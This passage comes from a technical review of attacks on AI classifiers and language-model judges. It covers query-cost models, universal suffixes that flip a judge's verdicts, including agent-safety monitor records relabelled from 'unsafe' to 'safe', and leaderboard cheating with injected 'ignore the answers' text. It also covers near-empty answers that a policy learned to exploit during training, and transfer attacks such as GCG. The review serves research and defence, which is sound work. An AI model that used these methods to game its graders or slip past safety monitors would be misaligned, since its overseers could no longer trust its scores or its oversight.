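Suppose queries cost $2.40 per thousand. The original attack then costs 54 cents and the new one 75 cents, so the original is cheaper. Now suppose a social network uses the same detector and blocks an account after seven flagged pictures, and a replacement account costs $5. The original attack uses up 25 accounts, or $125, and the new one uses up 12, or $60. Setting the two costs equal in the formula gives

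225c₀ + 172c_flagged = 311c₀ + 79c_flagged, so c_flagged ≈ 0.92c₀.

The new attack is therefore the better choice once being flagged hurts the attacker about as much as making one extra query. Debenedetti and colleagues guessed from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that a flagged query hurts the attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as one that passes. Meta restricted accounts for a day after seven violations.

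### Passing queries also cost something

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, objected that these attacks treat passing queries as free. The modified HopSkipJump makes about a million passing queries for every hundred flagged ones. If a platform closes an account after ten violations, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. But X, formerly Twitter, allowed 2,400 posts per account per day, so an attacker who opens a new account at each daily limit needs about 400 accounts for the passing queries. (A patient attacker could instead spread the posts over ten accounts and wait six weeks.)

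Their framework lets the attacker choose any ratio c* between the cost of a flagged query and that of a passing one. To find the boundary on a line, the attacker places each query 1/(c* + 1) of the way from the passing end to the flagged end. With c* = 1, this is binary search. With c* = 9 and a line of 1,000 segments, the first query is at segment 100, where it has a 90% chance of passing if the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere. As c* grows, the search approaches the step-by-step walk. At a ratio of 1,000, the total cost of binary search is about 2.5 times that of this method.

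They also changed the attack to estimate gradients by sampling around a point slightly inside the passing region, instead of around the boundary. The classifier then flags fewer samples, so the estimate gives each flagged sample more weight. This keeps the efficient part of HopSkipJump that Debenedetti and colleagues had to discard.

The gains depend heavily on the ratio. In one set of tests, adapting the strongest of the four attacks shrank the median change to the image by 5% at a ratio of 2 and by 38% at a ratio of 1,000, for the same total cost. The conference version, *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (2026), reports improvements of up to 40% in some settings. The adapted attacks also beat the modified HopSkipJump when only flagged queries counted.

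A real attacker would have to guess the ratio, since platforms publish little about how their filters work. The ratio may also change over time. Under the Meta rules that Debenedetti and colleagues describe, the seventh violation brought a one-day restriction and the tenth a thirty-day restriction, so the penalty grows as an account approaches its limit. Salmani and colleagues tested only images, and they expect text to be harder because it does not change smoothly.

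### Feedback from a model that answers in words

Many classifiers are now general-purpose language models. A developer might show one a picture, ask whether it contains a dog, and act on the yes or no. That answer is a label without a score, but the model can also answer other questions. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the model's written answers could replace the missing score.

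Asking the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B how confident it was did not work. As an attack gradually altered a picture, the model gave almost the same few numbers each time, usually 0, 5 or 95 out of 100. Asking it to compare two versions of the picture worked better. The researchers could check these comparisons against the model's internal scores. The model wrongly picked the worse version only when the two were close. It also missed many real improvements, but that only slowed the search.

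They then attacked ten models released in 2024 and 2025, using 57 photographs and at most 1,000 queries for each. A pixel value could change by up to about 13% of its range. The comparison attack caused the models to report the main object as absent in 5% to 51% of the photographs. A transfer attack built on three public image models, with no search on the target, did better against nine of the ten, with success rates of 32% to 93%. The comparison attack was most useful when added to the transfer attack. Against Claude Opus 4, the transfer attack succeeded on 32% of the photographs and the comparison attack on 26%, but starting the comparison attack from the transfer attack's images raised the rate to 65%.

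Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack in this way, but their data show no clear trend among models that can compare pictures, an ability the attack depends on. The Qwen results fit their conclusion, with the success rate rising from 5% to 21% to 47% as the models grew from 3 to 7 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest Qwen model always chose the first picture, whichever order the pictures came in. Among the Claude models, however, the attack succeeded on 46% of photographs with Haiku 3.5, the smallest of them, and on only 14% with Sonnet 3.7 and 26% with Opus 4. It also did worse against GPT-5 mini than against the older GPT-4o mini.

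The method also works on text. In tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model has to process, attack success rates on five models rose from 23–42% to 55–88%.

All of this requires an attacker who can choose the question put to the model. Someone who buys access to the model underlying an app's filter can ask which of two drafts it rates as less objectionable, but a user whose message only passes through the filter cannot.

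### One suffix for many documents

Jev, TypeSafe AI's judge for preset questions, returns probabilities to any developer who pays for access. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, tested how well an attacker could use those probabilities to mislead Jev. The attacker can add a short suffix to the document being judged but cannot change the developer's question. The suffix may not contain any word that names the subject of the question, so the correct answer should stay the same. They counted only cases in which Jev was right and confident before the attack.

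The researchers started with familiar prompt injections, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. None changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests. A developer who ran only these tests would have concluded that Jev was robust.

An automated search that used Jev's answers reversed the verdict on 58 of 180 documents (32%) from nine public datasets, using up to 2,000 queries per document. On emails, a 2,000-query search took about two minutes and cost about $0.10. Most successes came after the first thousand queries, and the success rate was still rising at the limit. Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers checked each success with ten new queries. For 50 of the 58 documents, at least six of the ten queries gave the reversed verdict.

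They also searched for suffixes that would work on documents Jev had not yet seen. For each dataset, they developed one suffix on ten documents and then added it to other documents. These suffixes reversed 114 of 264 verdicts (43%), while a neutral note reversed none. The search tried up to 5,000 candidates on ten documents each, or up to 50,000 queries. At the rate for emails, that would cost about $2.50, which an attacker would pay only once for any number of documents.

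Some suffixes also worked on questions they weren't developed for. In the best case, a suffix that Liu and colleagues developed for a question about computer science papers reversed 90% to 100% of verdicts in five other datasets, including one where the question was whether news stories were about sports. The average across all 72 pairings of a suffix with another dataset was 18%.

The tests closest to a security use asked Jev whether records of an AI agent's actions were safe. The universal suffixes changed the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" for 9 of 30 records in one dataset and 1 of 30 in the other. Both samples are small, and both rates are lower than the 43% for topic questions. An attacker would gain little from changing the answer to a topic question, such as whether a news story is about sports.

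The experiment also shows that penalties for flagged queries constrain an attacker's search only if the attacker has to run it on the service that imposes them. An attacker can instead develop a suffix on their own developer account, where an "unsafe" verdict is an ordinary result and not a violation, and then submit only the finished text to the target service.

### Services that watch their users

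*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that an automated black-box attack got past heavily defended safety classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. But the OpenAI test used accounts that were exempt from bans, and UK AISI notes that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned.

The same gap affects the comparison of 25 accounts with 12. Debenedetti and colleagues calculated these figures by dividing the number of flagged queries by seven. No platform closed any accounts, because the detector was a paid service whose operator expects customers to submit explicit pictures. On a social network, the operator might connect a new account with one it has just closed, or change the filter partway through the attack. Either would make the attack harder by an amount that cannot be estimated from this experiment.

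An account that uploads hundreds of nearly identical pictures can attract attention even if the filter flags none of them. The cost formula leaves out any defence that looks for such patterns.

Laboratory query counts can also make an attack look harder than it is. Many experiments require a change too small to notice, while someone trying to post a forbidden picture may accept visible damage. Experiments also usually start each search from scratch, but on a real service one user can pass a working suffix to another, who then needs only one query.

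## Experiments that query language-model judges

Unlike Jev, most LLM judges grade a whole answer, compare it with another answer, or check it against a reference. Some attacks on these judges use a fixed text, such as a paper's hidden instructions to an AI reviewer, that the attacker writes without seeing any verdict. Others use the judge's scores to choose what to try next, which requires repeated access to it.

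### A constant answer on a leaderboard

AlpacaEval 2.0 ranks chatbots by their answers to 805 instructions. A judge model (in 2024, a version of GPT-4) compares each answer with one from a reference model and picks the better one. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", programs that return the same text for every instruction. Texts containing only self-praise, such as a claim to meet every criterion, won fewer than 1% of the comparisons.

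A text that imitated the judge's own prompt did far better. It contained a command to ignore the answers above, followed by a fake instruction, "Output nothing", and two empty answers. Because the two were identical, the judge usually picked the first, which in the benchmark's default order had the null model's label, so the null model won. After the leaderboard's correction for answer length, this text had a win rate of 76.8%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified chatbot. Its uncorrected win rate was 59.5%, and the correction raised it because the text was short.

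This attack required knowing the wording of the judge's prompt but no feedback from the judge. The researchers then added a prefix and improved it by random search over 384 steps, using GPT-4's responses on ten public instructions. The corrected win rate rose to 86.5%, so most of the success on AlpacaEval came from the part of the attack that needed no queries. The search mattered more on MT-Bench, where it raised the judge's score for the null model from 7.75 to 9.55 on a scale of 1 to 10.

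### Near-empty answers marked as correct

A judge can be fooled even when it has the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions, while a larger one, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference and returned YES or NO. During the run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model answered 94% of the time with only "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90% of the model's answers correct.

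The run involved at most 120,000 graded answers, four per question, and included a small penalty for KL divergence from the original model. The behavior was probably easy to discover, because models often open a solution with a phrase like this and the policy only had to stop early.

The researchers then gave ten near-empty answers directly to a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five benchmarks, two on general subjects and three on mathematics, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME). None of the ten texts answers any question, so accepting one is clearly an error.

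| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one text on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| General-Verifier (specialized) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM (specialized) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
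| Master-RM-7B (retrained to resist) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

On average, the proprietary models accepted far fewer near-empty answers than the large open ones, but the small Qwen2.5-7B did about as well as Claude 4 Sonnet. The rates also varied widely between benchmarks. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the near-empty answers on one of the general benchmarks and 28% on AIME, while GPT-4o accepted 21.5% on GSM8K and 3.6% on AIME. An operator who tested a judge on one kind of question could easily have missed its weakness on another.

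Whether training would exploit such an error depends on how much reward the policy gets for trying to solve the problems. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to 48% of the AIME problems. A policy that could solve only 20% of them would get more reward by giving that sentence than by trying to solve them.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, not with the submitted one. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero, which fits this explanation. On one of the general benchmarks, however, the average fell only from 62% to 50%, so this can't be the only cause. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on the other general benchmark from 51% to 5%, but raised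 Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K from 13% to 88%.

A list of banned phrases would not solve the problem. The researchers searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to the phrases they already had. GPT-4o accepted one of the matches, "Let's do this step by step.", on half of the GSM8K questions.

They had more success with retraining. They started with 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had used to train Qwen2.5-7B as a specialized judge, Multi-sub RM. They added 20,000 solutions cut off after the first sentence, labelled them all wrong, and made sure they included none of the ten test texts. The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted almost none of the near-empty answers and agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did.

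The truncated solutions account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same model but was trained without them, already had an average rate of 1.1%. Most of the fall from Qwen2.5-7B's 12.6% therefore came from ordinary training on graded answers, while adding the truncated solutions mainly reduced the worst cases. Because the test used fixed texts, it does not establish how well Master-RM would resist a search aimed at it or a policy trained on its rewards.

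### Edits guided by the judge's scores

*Turning Bias into Bugs* presents BITE, an attack that adapts to the judge and can make eight kinds of edits to an answer. Four change the presentation by making the tone more cheerful, adding an emoji, adding Markdown formatting such as bold type, or turning the answer into structured data. The other four add redundant sentences, an irrelevant aside, an invented book citation, or a claim that most previous evaluators gave the answer 10 out of 10.

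BITE treats the choice of edit as a contextual bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options, sees the payoff, and learns which option suits which situation. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick one of the three best answers found so far and convert it, together with the question, into a list of 384 numbers, x.
2. For each edit b, compute xᵀθ_b + α√(xᵀA_b⁻¹x), and choose the edit with the highest total. The first term is the gain that past results predict. The second is larger for edits that BITE has rarely tried on similar answers, and α sets how much this counts.
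3. Have a small language model make the edit, submit the new answer to the judge, and use the change in score to update θ_b and A_b.

After 25 rounds, the attacker keeps the highest-scoring answer. The researchers tested five judges, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, on two chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. They report a success rate above 65% and score gains of 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale.

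They also ran simpler attacks for comparison. The table gives the results for factual questions. An attack succeeded if it raised the score by at least one point when the judge scored the answer alone, or changed the verdict in the attacker's favour when the judge compared the answer with another. The average gain in points is in brackets.

| Attack | AlpacaEval, scored alone | AlpacaEval, compared | Arena-Hard, scored alone | Arena-Hard, compared |
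|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain rewrite for clarity | 64% (+1.4) | 33% | 70% (+2.2) | 54% |
| Repeated plain rewrites | 78% (+1.9) | 50% | 87% (+3.0) | 70% |
| Random choice among the stylistic edits | 95% (+2.7) | 65% | 91% (+3.7) | 69% |
| BITE | 96% (+2.9) | 70% | 96% (+3.8) | 77% |

A single rewrite for fluency and clarity, with no feedback from the judge, achieved about half of BITE's gain in points. Choosing the stylistic edits at random achieved nearly all of the gain. The random version still uses the judge's scores to keep the best answers and build on them, so feedback seems to help mainly by showing which answers to keep.

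The bandit has little chance to learn much more because, as published, it starts over for each question and has to estimate 8 × 384 = 3,072 numbers from 25 scores. The paper proves a limit on how much BITE can lose by choosing the wrong edits, but for these settings the main term of that limit is about 15,000 points before constants, while the most it could lose in 25 rounds on a 9-point scale is 200 points.

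BITE compares well with JudgeDeceiver, an attack that uses the judge's weights to compute gradients and construct a text the judge will favor. Against three small open models, 600 steps of JudgeDeceiver gained 1.0, 2.0 and 0 points, while 25 rounds of BITE gained 1.5, 1.9 and 2.0. The third model reasons before it answers, which JudgeDeceiver's method does not handle. A better gradient attack might gain more, but BITE did not need the weights to gain points from these judges.

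The evidence on AI paper review is weaker than the BITE paper's discussion suggests. The researchers describe authors inflating the scores of their own submissions, but in the experiment BITE edited reviews of papers, not the papers themselves. The gains also varied widely, with DeepSeek-R1's average score rising from 5.7 to 7.6 and o3-mini's from 7.4 to 7.7. Li, Zhang and colleagues reworded real abstracts, which is closer to what an author would do.

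Automatic detectors did not catch BITE. An OpenAI prompt-injection detector flagged all the ordinary injections in the comparison but none of BITE's answers, even though one of BITE's edits makes a false claim about earlier evaluators. The researchers also had a second model check the judge's explanations for signs that style had influenced the score. On AlpacaEval, it flagged about 80% of the explanations, whether or not BITE had edited the answer. On Arena-Hard, it flagged 2.8% of the explanations for answers BITE had edited and 6.4% of those for answers it had not edited.

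### What re-asking the judge would achieve

BITE counts any higher score as a success and keeps the best of 25 attempts. A judge that gives slightly different scores to the same text would produce some successes under this rule even if the attacker changed nothing.

Suppose the judge gives an answer its usual score 80% of the time, one point more 10% of the time and one point less 10% of the time. If the attacker submits the unchanged answer once more, the score goes up with probability

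0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 17%.

If the unchanged text is resubmitted 25 times, the chance that at least one score beats the original is 84%, and the average gain is 0.9 points. If scores were fine-grained enough to prevent ties, the original would be the highest of the 26 with probability 1/26, so resubmitting would succeed 96% of the time, which equals BITE's highest success rate. A high success rate after 25 attempts is therefore poor evidence that the edits had any effect.

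If an attacker has the judge rescore an unchanged answer once, the second score is as likely to be lower as higher, so noise alone cannot produce a success rate above 50%. The single plain rewrite raised the score of 55% to 70% of answers, depending on benchmark and question type, so rewriting must have had a real effect. The size of BITE's gains also counts against noise as the whole explanation. If the noise followed a bell curve, the best of 25 scores would be about two standard deviations above average. For noise alone to produce BITE's average gains of 1.9 to 3.8 points, the judge's scores for an unchanged answer would need a standard deviation of one to two points.

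Judges' verdicts vary between repeats partly because of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, asked judges to repeat their verdicts on MT-Bench, and even the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict three times in only 61% of cases. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, set the temperature to zero and found much better agreement on the same benchmark, averaging 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. In essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats to temperature, depending on the judge.

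*Turning Bias into Bugs* does not report how much gain would have come from resubmitting unchanged answers to the judge. Scoring BITE's winning answers again, as Liu, Wang and Xiao did with their successes against Jev, would remove the part of the gain that came from lucky scores, but not any part that came from a consistent preference for certain styles. *LLM Judges as Raters* makes the same distinction about essay graders, whose errors lean in a direction specific to each judge, so averaging repeated scores makes the result more precise without correcting the bias.

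### Better writing or gaming

Some of the score gained through style may be deserved. People also prefer clear, well-organized answers, so rewriting an answer for clarity may improve it for human readers.

The stylistic edits are harder to defend. The instructions for one are to add sentences that contribute nothing, and for another to add irrelevant information. The invented citation and the claim about earlier evaluators are false. A judge that raises its score for these is making a mistake by almost any standard. But the results combine all eight edits, so they do not show how much of the gain came from false claims and how much from bold type.

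The researchers used GPT-5 and a measure of text similarity to test whether the edits preserved an answer's meaning. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-5 scored the redundant sentences 1.00, the claim about evaluators 0.94 and the invented citation 0.72. These tests don't measure whether the edits made the answer better or worse. To measure that, people would have to compare the original and edited answers without knowing which was which.

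One of the paper's defence tests gives indirect evidence that BITE had not improved the content of the answers much. A language model rewrote all the answers to remove stylistic features, and the judge scored them again. On AlpacaEval, the average score for BITE's answers fell from 8.5 to 6.7, while the score for the originals fell only from 6.4 to 6.3. On Arena-Hard, BITE's answers fell from 8.5 to 5.5 and the originals from 6.1 to 5.5. However, the test can't show how much of the fall came from removing style and how much from luck, because rescoring also removes the advantage of having picked the best of 25.

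### Judges released in 2026

Most of these experiments used judges from 2025 or earlier, as did the eight studies of attacks on judges that Al Masoud and colleagues review. In one of the eight, by Maloyan and Namiot, prompt injections succeeded on average 50% to 68% of the time against open models and 27% to 44% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In another, which tested 15 attacks on 12 models, changing the judge's prompt template alone could shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The survey also covers attackers with other kinds of access. In one study the attacker could edit the judge's written grading criteria, and in another, poisoning 1% of a judge's training data roughly tripled the attacker's score.

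The best judges of 2026 resist simple injections much better. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) asked judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, then added a note addressed to the evaluator in the incorrect answer. The note reversed 0.4% of initially correct verdicts for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, 1.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and 2.3% for both GPT-5.6 without reasoning and Claude Haiku 5.5.

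Cheaper judges from the same year can still be very easy to manipulate. The note reversed 77% of the correct verdicts of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Subramanian also tested 14 models that, like Jev, return probabilities without writing text, and their reversal rates ranged from zero to 49%. Jev's rate was 23%, although none of the ordinary injections that Liu and colleagues tried had changed its answers to questions about documents. Evidently, a judge that resists injections in one task may not resist them in another.

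*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested attackers that change their approach during a conversation. In a scenario about accepting a paper, the attacker invented some authority for its request. Claude Opus 4.6, as the attacker, succeeded in 47 of 60 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, but only once against GPT-5.4 and never against another copy of Opus 4.6. When the target had to protect a secret, Opus 4.6 was the most vulnerable, failing 38 times, compared with 14 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for Gemini.

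Evidence on whether judges favor longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found a correlation of at most about 0.01 between the judges' verdicts and the difference in length between two answers. This was far below what studies from 2023 had led them to expect, but they used only one prompt and switched reasoning off. Subramanian used a benchmark that pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in different styles. GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11 percentage points of accuracy when the incorrect answer was more elaborate. This test is closer to an attack, because an attacker can choose to elaborate only the wrong answers.

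Some judges also still favour an answer because of its position, a bias that the null-model attacks exploited in 2024. In Norman and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 chose one of the two positions about 58% of the time, while Opus 4.6 chose them almost equally often. An operator can cancel much of this bias by querying the judge twice and reversing the order of the answers the second time.

Subramanian's injection test used a fixed note, so the low success rates it found may understate what an adaptive attacker could do. Liu and colleagues' automated search against Jev often succeeded where their fixed injections had failed. A comparable search would be a much harder test for the strongest 2026 judges than the fixed-note test they have passed.

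## Experiments on attacks built on a substitute model

Attackers who search on the target itself leave a trail of failed queries that its operator can flag. A transfer attack avoids most of this:

1. The attacker obtains a surrogate by downloading a public model, buying access to a commercial one, or training a copy on the target's answers.
2. The attacker searches for inputs that the surrogate wrongly accepts. Failures cost nothing but time and fees, and an attacker who holds the surrogate's weights can also use gradients.
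3. The attacker keeps the inputs that work most reliably, perhaps on several surrogates.
4. The attacker submits those inputs to the target.

The target's operator sees only the last step. The attack's success depends on how often inputs that fool the surrogate also fool the target.

### Why errors carry over

The usual explanation is that models trained on similar data for similar purposes learn similar functions, and so make some of the same mistakes. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, illustrate this with two networks that compute the same function in different ways. The first turns an input x into an internal representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and outputs

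f(x) = w · φ(x).

The second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two Qs cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and an attack on the input that works on one also works on the other. But an attack that adds δ to the internal representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation, even the most damaging δ for the first network typically has only about √(2/(πH)) times as large an effect on the second. For H = 4,096 that is 1.2%, and half the time it moves the output in the wrong direction.

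A surrogate does not need to resemble the target internally, as long as it makes the same mistakes. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design on the same data from different random starting points. Patterns added to the images fooled the other classifiers about as often as the classifier they were made on, or slightly less often. Patterns added to a classifier's internal layers rarely worked on the others.

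Real surrogates and targets also differ in design and training data, so they share only some of their errors. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reports single patterns that each made a network misclassify most photographs and also worked well on other networks.

### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers had noticed by 2014 that the same altered image could fool more than one classifier. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues turned this into a black-box attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). They trained a substitute model on a remote classifier's answers, used the substitute to create altered images, and then used those images against the original classifier.

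Zou and colleagues extended transfer attacks to chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their method, GCG, uses an open model's gradients to find a string of tokens that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Strings found on open models also worked on commercial ones, including ChatGPT and Claude. Gupta and colleagues give a success rate of around 24% across GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2 for a string found on one open model, Vicuna.

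Later studies had less success transferring attacks between models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that such strings transferred poorly and inconsistently between open models. In the same year, teams led by Schaeffer and by Rando made images that got vision-language models to comply with harmful requests, but the images worked only on the models they were built on. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the images didn't transfer because a vision-language model converts an image directly into internal representations for its language component, so altering the image resembles attacking those representations.

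Text attacks on 16 vision-language models could transfer, but erratically. Each string was built on two models and tested on the other 14, where a single string's success rate could range from 0 to 100%. Transfer seemed stronger between models that shared a language component.

Altered images can still transfer between judges. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* reports that images altered to fool small open models also raised the scores given by larger models of the same families and by commercial models. This may be because raising an image's score is easier than making a model write a harmful reply.

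### Instructions that the judge never sees

A developer who wants a higher leaderboard rank can change the instructions a model receives before each question. The judge sees only the answers. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write these instructions, which they call preambles. Their surrogate judge was Command R+, a commercial model they queried through its interface. Command R+ critiqued each answer and scored it from 1 to 10.

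For each training question, the generator writes two preambles, p and p′. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, answers the question once with each preamble, and the judge gives the answers scores R and R′. Training adjusts the generator to reduce

[R − R′ − β(ln(π(p)/π₀(p)) − ln(π(p′)/π₀(p′)))]²,

where π(p) is the generator's current probability of writing p and π₀(p) is its probability before training. The expression is zero when the preamble with the higher score has become more likely relative to the other by a factor of e^((R−R′)/β). With the chosen β of 0.03, a one-point difference in score calls for a factor of about 10¹⁴. The generator can therefore drift very far from ordinary prose, and some of the resulting preambles were repetitive or meaningless. The answers remained fluent.

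The longest training run made at most 128,000 queries to the judge, which cost about $500. Alazraki and colleagues then used the generator on MT-Bench, a set of questions it had not seen. Command R7B, a small model, generated the answers, and three other judges scored them. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Judge | Without preambles | With preambles | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (used in training) | 7.29 | 7.93 | 0.64 |
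| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.71 | 0.31 |

The other judges' gains were half to three-quarters as large as the training judge's. The training judge's gain has a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 1.00. If the other judges' intervals are as wide, the smallest gain could be due to chance, though it would be a coincidence for all three to be positive.

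The effect was weaker in other tests. With Command R+ as the judge, two stronger answering models gained only 0.35 and 0.16 points, and the researchers did not test these models with the other judges. On Arena-Hard, which is scored out of 100, preambles added 3.5 points when Command R+ judged and 1.2 when GPT-4 did, but the GPT-4 gain is within the variation between runs.

The higher scores were mostly undeserved. About 60% of Command R7B's gain came from mathematics, where its average score rose from 3.4 to 6.5. But together, the three answering models correctly answered 45.9% of mathematics and reasoning questions without preambles and 44.2% with them. The judge had reference answers for these questions, so it should have detected that accuracy had not improved. The researchers suspect that the judge was responding to layout, because the new answers had clearer paragraphs and headings.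 People who rated Command R7B's answers without knowing which were written with preambles gave them an average of 6.22 without preambles and 6.24 with them.

Neither a software filter nor human experts could reliably spot the answers written with preambles. The filter measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model, and flagged an answer if any ten-token stretch scored too high. Its threshold allowed false alarms on up to 5% of normal answers. It missed 90% of the preamble answers but only 4% of those ending in a four-word phrase that earlier researchers had designed to raise scores. Sixteen machine-learning experts who had descriptions of all the attacks labelled 14% of the preamble answers as attacked, compared with 12% of normal answers. They caught at least 95% of the answers containing the four-word phrase, an invented citation or a claim about popularity.

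The preambles may be gibberish, but the judge receives an ordinary, well-organized answer. An operator who sees only the answers has little to detect.

### Short strings from a small model

The preamble generator learned from scores alone. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, used more information from the surrogate, namely its numerical scores for possible next tokens. They studied judges that compare a response with a reference answer and reply YES or NO. If z_YES and z_NO are the model's scores for the two words, the judge accepts the response when

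F = z_NO − z_YES < 0.

Their search prompts the surrogate for ways a solution to a given question might begin and collects likely continuations of one to seven tokens. It then submits each one to the surrogate as the whole response and keeps those the surrogate accepts. Because the strings come from a language model's predictions, another model might well produce them during training. The search takes 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor for each combination of model and dataset.

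To test transfer, the researchers took strings found on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used them against LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter judge built on Llama 3.1 that scores answers from 1 to 5. They report that the share of answers scoring 4 or more, among those that deserved low scores, rose from 37.7% to 80.9%. The 80.9% is an average of the results for the best string at each of six lengths, so a typical string would do worse.

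The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It defines each rate as a share of 100 answers, but several rates are not whole percentages. All six rates equal 20 divided by the number of strings tested at that length. For strings of four tokens, the paper counts 33 successes among 20 strings. The 80.9% figure is therefore unreliable, though the attack may well have transferred, since the average score reportedly rose from 2.7 to 4.2.

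The same paper has better evidence on model families. Li, Wu and Liu tested two judges, each with strings found on models of its own family and strings found on models of other families. In the rates below, a question counts as a success if any string in the set made the judge accept.

| Judge | Strings from its own family | Strings from other families | Other families, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
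| Omni-Judge (based on Llama 3) | 99.1% | 30.4% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.4% | 98.3% | 94.5% |

The filter removed strings containing the special markers that structure a chat, names of roles such as "assistant", or words such as "answer" and "yes". Omni-Judge accepted almost none of the remaining strings found on other model families. It was mainly vulnerable to Llama's own chat markers, which appeared in many of the strings found on Llama models. Qwen3-30B accepted ordinary text from any family. It accepted the single word "Okay" followed by a comma on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset.

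These rates are for strings submitted without a solution. When the researchers added the strings to the end of a wrong answer instead, the success rate was 58% against Omni-Judge and 23% against Qwen3-30B, again counting an attack as successful if any of hundreds of strings worked.

A failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a judge is robust. Strings found on general-purpose models fooled another judge, General-Verifier, on less than 4% of questions in every dataset. The researchers then wrote ten texts that imitated the layout of General-Verifier's prompt, and at least one of them worked on 32% of the questions from a mathematics benchmark.

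### Attacks that transferred poorly

Some attacks that change an answer's style did not transfer well between judges. *Turning Bias into Bugs* took answers that BITE had successfully edited for one judge and gave them to four others. Success rates were low and depended on the direction of transfer. All five judges favoured longer answers and italics, but they differed on other features, such as special characters, which raised scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash and lowered them from o3-mini.

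Part of this failure may be due to luck in the original scores. BITE keeps the best of 25 scores for each question, and a lucky score from one judge will not carry over to another. With the noisy judge from the earlier example, resubmitting an unchanged answer 25 times would usually produce a "success", but only 17% of those successes would appear to transfer to a second judge with the same noise. This is an extreme case, because BITE's edits had some real effect.

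*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks transferred weakly from one reward model, Skywork, and not at all between two Nemotron reward models. Its attack, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write answers that score highly on the target and poorly on a second reward model, so it partly selects for answers that do not transfer. When the target was the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the second model was the 70-billion-parameter one, so the training rewarded failure to transfer from the larger model to the smaller. When the smaller model was the target, the second model was an unrelated in-house one, so the training did not directly reward failure to transfer to the larger model.

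### Style, tokens and families

These results may differ because judges across model families favor similar styles, while similar reactions to particular tokens occur mainly within a family. The table compares the main results, although the studies measured success in different ways.

| What the attacker changes | Surrogate and target | Result on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Style, through preambles | Different families | Half to three-quarters of the original gain |
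| Style, through BITE's edits | Mostly different families | Low and uneven success |
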